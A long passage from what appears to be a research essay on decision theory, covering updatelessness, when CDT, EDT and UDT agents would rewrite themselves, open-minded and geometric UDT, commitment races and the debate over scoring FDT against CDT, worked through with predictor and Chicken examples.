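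- If Omega pays out with a probability that averages the agent's answers over both possible trial results, the {p} agent still refuses, because it now considers tails unlikely. The {p, q} agent pays. Always paying is worth $450 under its prior, and paying only with the 5% coin is worth $247.50.

In both versions, the {p, q} agent's policy can specify different acts for different trial results. The results do not change how the agent weighs the two coins, but they can still change what it does.

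Real agents cannot list everything they might learn. Soto suggests that they would instead commit to a program that sorts information as it arrives. An agent learns things by working out what the program would accept, so it has to adopt the program before fully understanding what the program will do.

### The cost of learning and the cost of not learning

Suppose Omega uses the parity of the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent regards odd and even as equally likely. If the agent learns the digit and uses it in all its choices, it will refuse to pay when the parity is the losing one, giving up a policy that was worth $450. But the digit may also be useful elsewhere. If a quiz show offers $100 for naming the parity, knowing it is worth $50 more than guessing. An agent that is certain to be on the show and has a probability m of meeting Omega gains $50 from learning the digit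 and loses an expected $450 × m. If it must either learn the digit and use it in every choice or not learn it at all, it should learn it only when m is below one in nine.

Yudkowsky objected that this is not what updatelessness means. In his view, an updateless agent learns new information and reacts to it as its past self would have wanted, so it can work out the digit, win the quiz and pay Omega anyway. He thinks a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless somebody deliberately punishes it for what it knows and is worse off for doing so.

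Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn and may choose to let its later acts depend on what it learns. He said the trade-off lies in that choice, because letting an act depend on a fact helps the agent in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. He knows of no rule, independent of the agent's beliefs, for when an act should depend on a fact. The agent has to decide from its prior, before it knows which situations it will face, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

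Yudkowsky is right about UDT as its formula defines it, because a policy lists an act for every observation. But the agent can combine the two gains only if it has foreseen at least one of the two situations. If it had foreseen only Omega, it could commit to paying and otherwise use the digit freely. If it had foreseen only the quiz, it could plan to look up the digit, answer and forget it. An agent that has foreseen neither has to decide in general terms how far to let mathematical discoveries change its choices, and either answer could lead to large losses.

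### Whether a partial version can be a stopping point

Soto also holds that only complete updatelessness is dynamically stable. Before the {p} agent sees the trial flips, it expects the version of the game in which Omega averages over them. By its current probabilities, its own policy is worth $247.50 and the {p, q} agent's is worth $450, so it gains $202.50 by committing to ignore the trial flips too. The same reasoning applies to any other fact that a predictor might average over, so an agent that foresees enough such cases moves to the top of the lattice.

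The simplest reply is that an agent becomes more updateless only if it expects to gain by it. If the {p} agent thinks it has a 1% chance of meeting this Omega, ignoring the trial flips is worth about $2 to it. But it would then have to plan in advance how to use the trial flips for every other purpose, and if this costs more than $2, it does better to stay as it is. Partial updatelessness is then a fixed point in the same sense as CDT is for an agent that never expects to meet a predictor. The weakness of this reply is that such an agent may change again whenever it thinks of a new situation.

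More foresight would not make every agent equally updateless, however, because what an agent already knows when it considers committing limits how updateless it becomes. Before the trial flips take place, the agent has a reason to commit to ignoring them. Once it has seen the 95% coin and updated, it values paying at −$70 in the averaging version and no longer has that reason.

#### New possibilities

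The case for complete updatelessness assumes that the prior covers everything that could happen. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. A closed-minded agent keeps its old policy, if that policy still specifies an action. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with what it has already done. The agent thus replaces its prior with one that covers more possibilities, whereas ordinary updating would condition the prior on what the agent has seen.

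Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, and each either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. The other driver moves first, but he predicts her policy perfectly and responds to it. If she would dare whatever he did, he swerves, so always daring is her best policy.

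Suppose that he dares, and only then does it occur to Alice that some drivers are "crazy" and dare no matter what. If c is the probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, always daring was worth −10c and swerving whenever the other driver dares was worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 1/10. For example, if she thinks she should have given the two types of driver equal weight, always daring was worth −5, so she swerves.

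If she settles on a 5% probability that the other driver is crazy, daring had an expected value of −0.5, and she sticks with daring. A normal driver would have foreseen this and swerved, so the driver in front of her must be crazy, and she crashes for −10. In this respect she is as updateless as an agent that pays Omega after heads.

Open-mindedness can also make Alice exploitable. With equal weights, a normal driver can foresee that if he dares, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1 from him instead of the 0 a closed-minded Alice would get. Macé and colleagues consider a version of open-mindedness in which the agent returns to its old policy whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. But Alice would then dare, which is worth −5 under her revised prior. They show that in general an agent cannot both avoid this sort of exploitation and follow the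 best policy under its revised prior, and they prefer to accept the exploitation.

They leave open when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded, but they think it would do so only if open-mindedness took more computation, if the agent expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or if others treated it differently for being open-minded. The last could happen if other agents found a closed-minded policy easier to simulate and so took it more seriously as a commitment.

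If none of these applies, open-mindedness seems to pass the weak test for a fixed point. The open-minded and closed-minded policies differ only in situations that the agent has not yet conceived of, and its present prior gives those situations no weight, so the two policies tie. But an agent that has often been surprised could suspect that others will use its next surprise against it, and that suspicion alone might lead it to adopt the closed-minded policy.

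An agent might revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, but one of the original proposal's authors adds, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that it might also reflect on how priors ought to be set and change its mind. Demski's essay argues for this with an example. Suppose people know how to build a UDT system with the right preferences and want to give it their own prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The system could work out which candidate is correct, and people would want it to update on the answer. If it were updateless about this question too, it would trade off one candidate against the other forever, possibly with catastrophic results by the standard of the correct one. Demski thinks that any agent still working out which prior it endorses is in a similar position. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* goes further and concludes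 that people should want to build agents that keep updating at least until the agents know more than their makers.

#### Learning slowly

Another way to be partly updateless is to take facts into account late. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski supposes that Omega returns every week with the same request, always based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid out every week instead. With the stakes used here, paying has an expected value of $450 per visit under the prior, so a UDT agent pays every time. After a hundred weeks it has handed over $10,000 and knows it will never receive anything.

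Demski proposes a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent uses a prior that lags behind what it knows but keeps updating. If the lag is a year, the agent pays Omega for 52 weeks and then stops. It can still benefit from some updateless policies, but it eventually takes every fact it learns into account.

An imagined critic in the essay's dialogue objects that such an agent has a reason to modify itself. Judged by the agent's first prior, the objection is correct. Stopping after a year gives up $450 for every later visit, so at the outset the agent would rather install a procedure that never stops. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT avoids self-modification either. *Understanding Trust* has since supplied some proofs, but only for idealised agents.

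Another of Demski's answers has held up better. The critic claims that an agent has to regard its own prior as the best available description of the world. Demski replies that this is true only when the prior is compared with beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and an agent can think the same of its own future beliefs. In principle, the agent could treat its future beliefs as another observation and plan a response to each set of beliefs it might come to hold. But its present prior would then have to describe all of those sets, and a limited agent may lack the capacity for that.

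An earlier proposal by Demski, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), uses a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that improves the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the results to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy, which specifies how to act on what the longer run finds. If Omega bets on a digit of pi that the short run can't determine, the agent chooses to pay while it still regards odd and even as equally likely, and it keeps to that choice after the long run has found the digit.

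It is hard to decide how long the short run should be. If it is too long, it works out the digit and the agent refuses to pay. If it is too short, the agent chooses its policy using nearly arbitrary beliefs. Demski offers no principle for choosing the length and calls the method "a dirty trick". A commenter suggested using an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one, but the agent would still need a way to choose that run's length.

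Soto thinks real agents work roughly this way, with a small, fast reasoner recommending policies to a larger one. The small reasoner also learns, but much more slowly, so the agent might pay Omega for a long time before the small reasoner changed its mind. He believes no method can solve the problems this one leaves unsolved, because they come from the trade-off between updating and not updating.

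This arrangement is not fully stable either. In Demski's version, the policy probably would not replace itself with another of similar speed, because it could consult the inductor about what that policy would do and then do the same. But this applies to a policy that the agent has locked in, and Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. If the small reasoner goes on learning, it may foresee a case in which its later recommendations will differ from those it would make now, which would give it a motive to freeze itself. It stays a slow learner only if it expects to gain more from further learning than from freezing, or if it cannot describe its future views well enough to compare the two.

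### Bargaining between possible worlds

Demski's more recent proposals give an agent a different reason to update. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), an AI system considers it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows, and it will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling a universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If people care only about their own universe, the best policy is to make whichever they turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average. UDT therefore learns what people want without any special instruction.

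The result changes if people care equally about what would have happened in the other possible universe. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while matching people's values is still worth 95. A UDT system therefore makes only rainbows, even after it discovers that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the system acts as an updating agent would, which here gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. The system chooses the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over these amounts. In this example, neither party can gain unless the other loses, so both stay at these amounts. In other cases they can trade, and each does at least as well as it would under an updating agent.

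A commenter objected that if people don't mind which universe the rainbows are in, it is correct to make only rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the equal odds express uncertainty about what people truly value, and a policy of making only rainbows risks giving their true values nothing. Demski also acknowledges a technical weakness in the proposal. If any two hypotheses rank outcomes in exactly opposite ways, no change can be better under both, so the product can't rise above zero. The method then no longer favours even changes that are better under some hypotheses and worse under none.

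An agent that has adopted this bargain behaves like a UDT agent with an altered prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, so it has no motive to change. But an ordinary UDT agent would not adopt the bargain in the puppy case, because under its "honest" prior the bargain is worth 95 and making only rainbows is worth 100. Geometric UDT is therefore another fixed point that agents starting from ordinary UDT need not reach.

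Demski has since extended the idea from human values to an agent's own values. A common purpose unites an agent's choices at different moments. If the agent is certain of that purpose, all its possible selves should cooperate, and it behaves like a UDT agent. But it may care only about what happens in the real world. Learning how Omega's coin landed then also tells it which world it cares about. The more facts it treats this way, the more it updates. Demski says the details are not yet worked out.

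On this picture, an agent could refuse to pay Omega without any conflict between its earlier and later selves. If the versions of the agent in the heads and tails worlds must agree before it binds itself, they will not agree to pay in a single game, because the heads version would lose $100 and get nothing back. The agent would decline to bind itself before the toss and refuse to pay after heads. Soto's argument that partial updatelessness is unstable applies to agents that rank policies by their average value over all the worlds in the prior. This agent does not, so the $450 average gives it no reason to change.

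## How the starting theory, timing and expectations select the end point

Reflection has several possible stopping points. An example with two predictors shows that the one an agent reaches depends on its starting theory, when it can rewrite itself and what it expects to encounter.

### Two predictors and three chances to change

Predictor A scans the agent's code at 9am, and predictor B scans it at 11am. At 2pm the agent plays one game of Newcomb's problem against each of them, with the usual prizes. It can't see what is in the opaque boxes until it has made both choices. Each predictor is right 99% of the time, even if the agent rewrites itself after her scan, because she can work out from the old code what the agent will become. The agent knows all this and is sure that it is not a simulation. It gets one free chance to install a successor, at 8am, 10am or noon.

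For a CDT agent at 8am, both scans still lie ahead, so both forecasts will be effects of whatever it installs. A game in which its successor takes one box is worth $990,000, and a game in which its successor takes both is worth $11,000. The totals are:

- One box in both games: $990,000 + $990,000 = $1,980,000
- One box in one game, both boxes in the other: $990,000 + $11,000 = $1,001,000
- Both boxes in both games: $11,000 + $11,000 = $22,000

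The agent installs a successor that takes one box each time.

A CDT agent that gets its chance at 10am can still affect B's forecast but not A's. Let a be the probability it gives to A's opaque box being full. It uses the same a for every successor it considers:

| Successor's policy | Value to a CDT agent at 10am |
|---|---|
| One box with A, one box with B | a × $1,000,000 + $990,000 |
| Both boxes with A, one box with B | a × $1,000,000 + $991,000 |
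| One box with A, both boxes with B | a × $1,000,000 + $11,000 |
| Both boxes with A, both boxes with B | a × $1,000,000 + $12,000 |

Taking both boxes with A and one with B has the highest expected payoff whatever a is. The agent can work out that A probably foresaw this, so it sets a at 1% and expects $10,000 + $991,000 = $1,001,000.

By noon the agent can no longer influence either box. If b is the probability that B's box is full, every policy is worth (a + b) × $1,000,000, plus $1,000 for each game in which the successor takes both boxes. CDT already takes both boxes in both games, so the agent has nothing to gain from a successor. It puts a and b at 1% each and expects $20,000 + $2,000 = $22,000.

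The times of the scans don't affect an EDT agent, which values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000 throughout the day. It takes one box twice, expects $1,980,000, and gains nothing from being able to modify itself. The CDT agent loses $979,000 for each scan that happens before it can modify itself.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides Newcomb's problem into the stages before and after the predictor gathers her information. He recommends committing to one-boxing in the earlier stage and regards two-boxing as rational in the later one. At 10am the agent is in the later stage with A and the earlier stage with B, so his advice produces the same mixed policy that the CDT agent installs.

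Being able to commit is not enough if the agent hears about the game too late. Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. He observes that if they can, and they know about the game before the prediction, they will still take one box when the time comes. An agent might be able to rewrite itself at 8am but first hear of either predictor at noon. It would then be no better off than an agent that could first rewrite itself at noon, unless the successor it installed at 8am was general enough to cover games it had not thought of.

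The example does not require near-perfect predictors. If a predictor has accuracy q, switching from two boxes to one before her scan raises her expected payoff by (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. That is $979,000 at 99% and $799,000 at 90%. Soares and Fallenstein use 90% in an example of an artificial agent that faces a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well.

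### EDT's successor

An EDT agent has no reason to change in the two games, where it takes one box twice, as a UDT agent does. The two agents act differently in a third game, a counterfactual mugging in which Omega has already tossed the coin, the agent saw it land heads before 8am, and Omega will ask for $100 in the evening. The EDT agent has already updated on heads, so at 8am it keeps EDT and later refuses to pay. Its expected total is $1,980,000. The UDT agent pays, so its expected total given heads is $1,979,900. But under the UDT agent's prior, its policy had an expected total of $1,980,450, compared with $1,980,000 for the EDT agent's policy.

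The result changes if the EDT agent can rewrite itself before it sees the coin. In the next table, Omega scans the agent before the agent learns how the coin landed. Each entry is the value the agent assigns to a policy of paying minus the value it assigns to a policy of refusing, when it can choose a successor.

| When the agent can modify itself | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega's scan | $450 | $450 | $450 |
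| After the scan, before seeing the coin | −$50 | $450 | $450 |
| After seeing heads | −$100 | −$100 | $450 |

A CDT agent must act before the scan and an EDT agent before it sees the coin, the same deadlines as for signing a contract to pay Omega. According to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an EDT agent ends up behaving as an updateless one would only if, before it learns the crucial fact, it fully understands the problem and has a chance to precommit.

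EDT agents can also need to modify themselves in time when CDT agents don't. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a company scandal that would cost the program $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the program a letter asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. She explains this rule in the letter.

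Once an EDT program has read the letter, it treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal and refusing as evidence that there is one. It prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. A CDT program refuses because paying cannot undo a scandal.

Before the letter arrives, the EDT program can compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. A program that would pay receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A program that would refuse expects to lose only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An EDT program that can modify itself before the letter arrives therefore installs a successor that refuses. If it can modify itself only after the letter arrives, installing that successor would be evidence of a scandal, so it keeps EDT and pays.

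The procedure that an EDT agent installs has a formula like the one for son-of-CDT, with conditioning in place of the causal "do":

Son-of-EDT, installed at t: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | install π at t, O = oₜ]; then do π(o)

The successor still uses what the parent had observed by time t. It also evaluates policies by what the parent's act of installing them would indicate, which can differ from what the successor's own acts would indicate.

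*When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (Finnveden) gives an example of the difference. Alice and Bob each deploy an agent, which can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy an agent that always keeps its dollar or an "updateless EDT" agent that chooses by her prior. Bob has the same two options. Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either one, and she doesn't see her choice of agent as evidence about his. But she is nearly certain that two updateless agents would make the same move.

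If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will calculate that sending the money is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and that keeping it is worth about $0, because keeping it suggests that any updateless agent on Bob's side keeps its dollar too. It will therefore send the money. Alice, however, expects an average of $5 from Bob's side whichever agent she deploys. She values the updateless agent at $4 and the one that keeps its dollar at $5, so she deploys the latter. This means son-of-EDT differs from updateless EDT. Finnveden thinks the result generalises, so that an EDT agent would want its successor to cooperate based on the parent's correlations with others rather than the successor's own.

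Those correlations can unexpectedly lead an agent to help someone who influences its choice, even if it has no influence on theirs. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to do the corresponding thing, Bob's does the same for Carol's, and Carol's does the same for Alice's, with no influence in the opposite direction. Sending money to Bob gains Alice nothing, because it is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol. Sending money to Carol, who influences Alice, is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so it is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to her.

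Suppose each agent can also pay $0.10 to find out whether the person who seems able to influence it really can, and each influence is equally likely to be complete or absent. If Alice investigates Carol and sends money only when Carol's influence is real, she expects 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90. Son-of-EDT would likewise keep investigating which agents its parent was correlated with when the parent rewrote itself. Two EDT agents that rewrote themselves at different times could therefore end up helping different people.

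Finnveden's results assume that nobody predicts or observes anybody else's choice, so they do not apply directly to games with A, B or Omega. For example, if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, the updateless agent would be the much better choice.

### What the agent expects to meet

So far the CDT agent has been certain that it will play B, and rewriting itself has been free. Suppose instead that, at 10am, it thinks it has a probability p of playing B, and modification costs k. If it plays, the change raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. If it does not, the change gains nothing. It therefore modifies itself when

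p × $979,000 > k

If changing costs $10,000, a CDT agent will change only if p is above about 1.02%. An agent that puts p at 2% expects a net gain of $9,580 and changes. An otherwise identical agent that puts p at 0.5% expects a net loss of $5,105 and doesn't. If B then turns up, the agent that changed expects $980,000 after costs and the other expects $11,000. Learning after 11am that B is coming would not help the second agent, because the box is already full or empty by then.

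The p in this formula is the agent's own estimate, so a poor estimate can lead it to a different decision procedure even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

Waiting can be better than changing immediately. If the agent were sure to hear about B before the scan, it could keep its $10,000 until it knew it needed to spend it. With p at 2%, waiting would be worth 0.02 × ($979,000 − $10,000) = $19,380, about twice the $9,580 from changing immediately. The agent should change immediately only if the chance that the news would come too late is more than about 51%.

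#### Patches that tie

Even when it is clear that the agent should change, its expectations may not determine what it should change into. Suppose that at 10am a CDT agent is choosing between a narrow patch and a general theory. The patch is to take one box with B, never remove this instruction, and otherwise use CDT. The general theory is to take one box with anybody who scans the agent after 10am, and otherwise use CDT. The difference in their value is a sum over the situations s that the agent might meet:

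V(narrow) − V(general) = Σ P(s) × [value of the narrow patch in s − value of the general theory in s]

The two successors act alike in the games with A and B, so those situations add nothing to the sum. They act differently against C, a predictor who scans the agent at 1pm, but this also adds nothing if the agent assigns zero probability to meeting C. The sum is then zero, and both belong to S(CDT).

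If C appears anyway, the agent with the general theory expects $990,000 from her. The agent with the patch expects $11,000, unless it hears about her in time to write another patch. Which of the two the agent becomes depends on something other than the expected-value calculation at 10am, such as a tie-breaking rule or the order in which the agent happened to consider its options.

Giving C even a one-in-a-million chance breaks an exact tie, because the general theory is then worth about 98 cents more than the patch. The agent then chooses the general theory unless it costs at least that much more to write. An agent with a broad prior gives some probability to nearly everything, so it will meet few exact ties. But its choice may then depend on very small probabilities, for which it has little evidence, and on very small differences in programming costs.

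A tie can also lead a CDT agent to adopt FDT. The successor it installs at 8am would normally take one box with A and B but both boxes with anyone who had scanned it earlier, while FDT takes one box with all of them. If the agent is certain that nobody scanned it before 8am and expects no other games, the two tie at $1,980,000. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance of playing a predictor who did scan it earlier, the exception for old scans is worth $1,000 × 0.000001, or a tenth of a cent. An agent that had to pay more than that to write the exception would install plain FDT. As the stakes in old correlations rise, as they do in retro blackmail, the exception becomes worth paying for and the agent no longer chooses plain FDT.

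### Learning and committing in a different order

When an agent only updates its beliefs, the order of the evidence doesn't affect its final beliefs. Learning that a coin is fair and then that it landed heads leaves the agent with the same probabilities as learning these facts in the opposite order. Order matters once the agent can also make commitments. An EDT agent that installs a successor and then sees heads hands Omega $100, while one that sees heads and then chooses a successor keeps its money. Both agents had the same options and end up with the same information, but they run different procedures.

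Commitments between separate parties can work the same way. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers, each with an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the logarithm of what it controls, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 0.5 × log 10,000 + 0.5 × log 1 = log 100. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each side 5,000.

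After one side has won, it has nothing to gain from the agreement. Before that, a moderate amount of learning does no harm. A side with probability w of winning values the gamble at 10,000ʷ units, which stays below 5,000 until w is about 0.92. The leader would therefore still accept an even split with an 80% chance of winning, but not with a 95% chance. Finnveden similarly argues that EDT agents may have reason to avoid learning too much about their bargaining positions before they can commit.

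Committing early is risky too, because an agent that installs a permanent successor may give up later opportunities to understand the world and reflect on its values. Forethought's main worry about early deals is that the parties give up these opportunities. The agent can reduce this risk by choosing a policy that responds to what it learns, but only for discoveries it can foresee well enough to plan for.

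The order in which an agent makes commitments may also matter. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses ways of bargaining that would make conflict less harmful for every party. One of them is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it originally cared about. Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that committed to resisting every threat before it thought of surrogate goals might have ruled out the better option.

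### Racing to commit

Other agents can pressure an agent to commit before it has learned much. In the game of Chicken, the payoffs are as before, with 0 for daring alone, −1 for swerving when the other driver dares, and −10 each for a crash. Suppose that two uncommitted drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.5, and that an uncommitted driver who learns that the other has committed to daring will swerve.

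Let c be the probability that the other driver has already committed to daring. Committing to dare is then worth −10c, because it leads to a crash if he has committed and makes him swerve if he has not. If he will not commit while she waits to find out, waiting is worth −c − 0.5(1 − c), or −0.5 − 0.5c, so committing is better when c is below 1/19, about 5.3%. If he will certainly commit while she waits, waiting is worth −1, and committing is better when c is below 10%.

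After thinking for a few seconds, a driver might estimate c at 2%. She values committing at −0.2 and waiting at −0.51, so she commits. If the other driver starts with the same estimate, he commits too, and both get −10. With more thought, each might have noticed that the other had the same reason to hurry. If this raised their estimates of c to 50%, committing would be worth −5 and waiting −0.75, and both would wait.

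But taking time to think seems dangerous to each driver. A driver who thinks for an hour may discover that the other has committed, and then the best she can do is swerve. She could discover this without seeing him, by working out what somebody in his position would do. This gives both drivers a reason to commit while they still know little about each other. If a driver installs an updateless procedure at that point, it will keep using the 2% estimate and value daring at −0.2, even when there is clear evidence that the other driver will not swerve. Open-minded updatelessness would allow the estimate to be revised if it had left out a possibility, but not if the driver had considered that possibility and misjudged it.

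The starting theory affects who enters the race. A CDT driver facing an exact copy that is deciding at the same moment treats the copy's choice as fixed, and commits if it starts with c at 2%. An EDT driver expects that the copy will almost certainly commit if it does, so it compares −10 with −0.5 and waits. Against a stranger whose reasoning it considers unrelated to its own, the EDT driver uses the same c for both options and commits, as the CDT driver does.

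Agents could remove the incentive to race by not always giving way to whoever commits first. Suppose a driver who meets a committed opponent swerves only 95% of the time. An opponent who commits first then expects 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is no better than the coin toss, and he expects less if she swerves slightly less often. When an opponent does commit, she expects −1.45 instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving. The policy works only if opponents foresee it, and she has to adopt it before she meets them. Both drivers must also regard the coin toss as fair. If one thinks he is entitled to the right of way, each may see the other as the aggressor, and they may still crash.

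### Different theories, different histories and different behaviour

The claim that several fixed points exist can mean that agents with different starting theories reach different end points, that agents with the same starting theory reach different end points under different histories, or that the end points lead to different behaviour. The evidence for each claim is different.

Testing whether different starting theories lead to different end points requires giving the agents the same history. At 10am, the CDT agent installs a successor that takes both boxes with A, while the EDT agent keeps a procedure that takes one. The agents have the same prizes, options and information, so only the starting theory explains the difference. At 8am, the games with A and B show no difference, because both agents end up taking one box in each game. Adding another game can still lead to different successors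 at 8am. If Omega has scanned the agent but the agent has not yet seen the coin, the EDT agent installs a successor that pays and the CDT agent installs one that refuses.

The three CDT agents in the example start with identical code but end with three different policies, only because they could rewrite themselves at different times. The timing of the scans doesn't affect EDT agents, but their choices depend on what they have already learned when they get the chance to rewrite themselves. A UDT agent's choices depend on neither of these, but they do depend on its prior, which it may have acquired through a rushed commitment.

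Son-of-CDT is one formula with different times filled in, so a defender of convergence could say that all CDT agents reach the same theory. But neither the 8am nor the 10am successor would adopt the other's time, and the difference is worth $979,000 in the game with A.

These results also depend on the CDT agent being certain that it is not a simulation. If it had enough credence that it was inside A's simulation of its 10am decision, it would install the same policy at 10am as at 8am.

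An argument in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a good reason to expect many agents to stop updating in the usual way. An agent may expect its later self to act against its present preferences but be reluctant to fix a specific policy now, because the later self will have more computing power. It should then make itself updateless and remove any values that depend on which particular agent it is or where it finds itself. If such situations are common, most later agents will descend from agents that made this change. These agents could still stop updating at different times or with different priors. For example, the 8am and 10am successors of CDT have both stopped updating but still disagree about A.

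Agents with different end points behave differently only in certain games. In the game with B, an EDT agent, a UDT agent and a CDT agent that rewrote itself at 8am or 10am all take one box, so an observer who watched only that game could not tell them apart. The observer could identify the CDT agent that changed at 10am from the game with A, and the UDT agent from its response to a request from Omega after all of them had seen heads. To distinguish the EDT agent from the CDT agent that changed at 8am, the observer would need something like a forecast made before 8am.

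## Whether further reasoning could single out one theory

Every agent discussed so far has chosen its successor by calculating expected values under its present theory, which is why the starting theory matters so much. A defender of convergence can reply that a capable agent would not reason so narrowly. It could notice that followers of one theory earn more than everyone else, or conclude that a theory is false because it recommends its own abandonment. It could also study decision theory as a philosopher would, without using its present theory to evaluate the options.

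### Keeping score

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the basis of how much its followers get. Nobody disputes the averages in Newcomb's problem, which are $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. But the smoking lesion problem shows that a decision theory can't be judged by averages alone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000, escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the lesion raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 99%. Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Smokers then average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and abstainers average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, yet Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should smoke.

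Their reason is that a smoker who gave up would still have the lesion. The abstainers' average doesn't measure how the same agent would have done by choosing differently, which is the comparison that matters. A causal decision theorist agrees and applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer who found the second box empty would have found it empty even if she had left the $1,000 behind.

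Suppose a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. It would say that taking one box would have left it with nothing, while an FDT agent in its place would say a million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the CDT agent is imagining a perfect predictor making a mistake. They admit that FDT agents also imagine impossible things, such as an empty second box when they can see that it is full. They say the only difference is the practical one that FDT agents get rich. But the theories disagree about whether a CDT agent would have got rich by choosing differently, so this difference cannot decide between them.

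Each theory corresponds to a different scoring rule:

| What would have been different if the agent had chosen differently | Better choice in Newcomb's problem | Better choice in the smoking lesion problem | Theory that makes both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the forecast nor the lesion | two boxes | smoke | CDT |
| Both the forecast and the lesion | one box | abstain | EDT |
| The forecast but not the lesion | one box | smoke | FDT |

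In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that claiming FDT does best in the classic cases begs the question, because each side already has its own account of which act has the higher expected value.

He also doubts that the third rule is definite. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision function, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent treats her forecast like the lesion and takes both boxes. Even if a predictor runs a simulation, it may be unclear whether she is computing the same function as the agent. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever an ordinary one shows it. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" on the foreign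 calculator, but different functions if it means "negative". He thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case to try to show a CDT agent going wrong by its own forecast. Death, who perfectly predicts where people will be, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. The agent can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and it values survival at $1,000,000. When it expects to stay, CDT favours fleeing, and when it expects to flee, CDT favours staying. Under a procedure that Joyce endorses, the agent settles on a 50.05% chance of staying and values each option at $499,500. It then chooses using a pseudorandom number that Death can also predict, so it is certain to die.

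Now someone offers to sell the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give the agent a real 50% chance of survival, which is also worth $499,500 after subtracting the expected cost of the journey. The agent therefore refuses to buy the coin, even though it expects to die without it and to have an even chance of surviving with it.

This is a more serious problem for CDT than ending up poorer than one-boxers, because the agent does not dispute the odds. But an EDT agent would buy the coin too, so the case gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

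#### Counting what agents actually win

One could compare the theories without asking what would have happened by giving each theory to many agents, setting them all the same problems and adding up their winnings. Everybody could agree on the totals, but they would depend on the problems and on the other agents. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if all ten do. Ten FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote, and each gains $999,000. Ten CDT agents who expect the others not to vote don't vote either, and gain nothing. An FDT agent among nine such CDT agents would also gain nothing.

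MacAskill similarly argues that the theory a parent should want a child to follow depends on the circumstances. If long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he did not know what was inside, he would hope that his child followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory.

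Even if everyone agreed on which theory does best in Newcomb's problem, not every agent would switch to it, because the comparison is between agents whose boxes have different contents. A CDT agent that chooses its successor after the predictor has filled the boxes would still reject FDT.

### Fair problems

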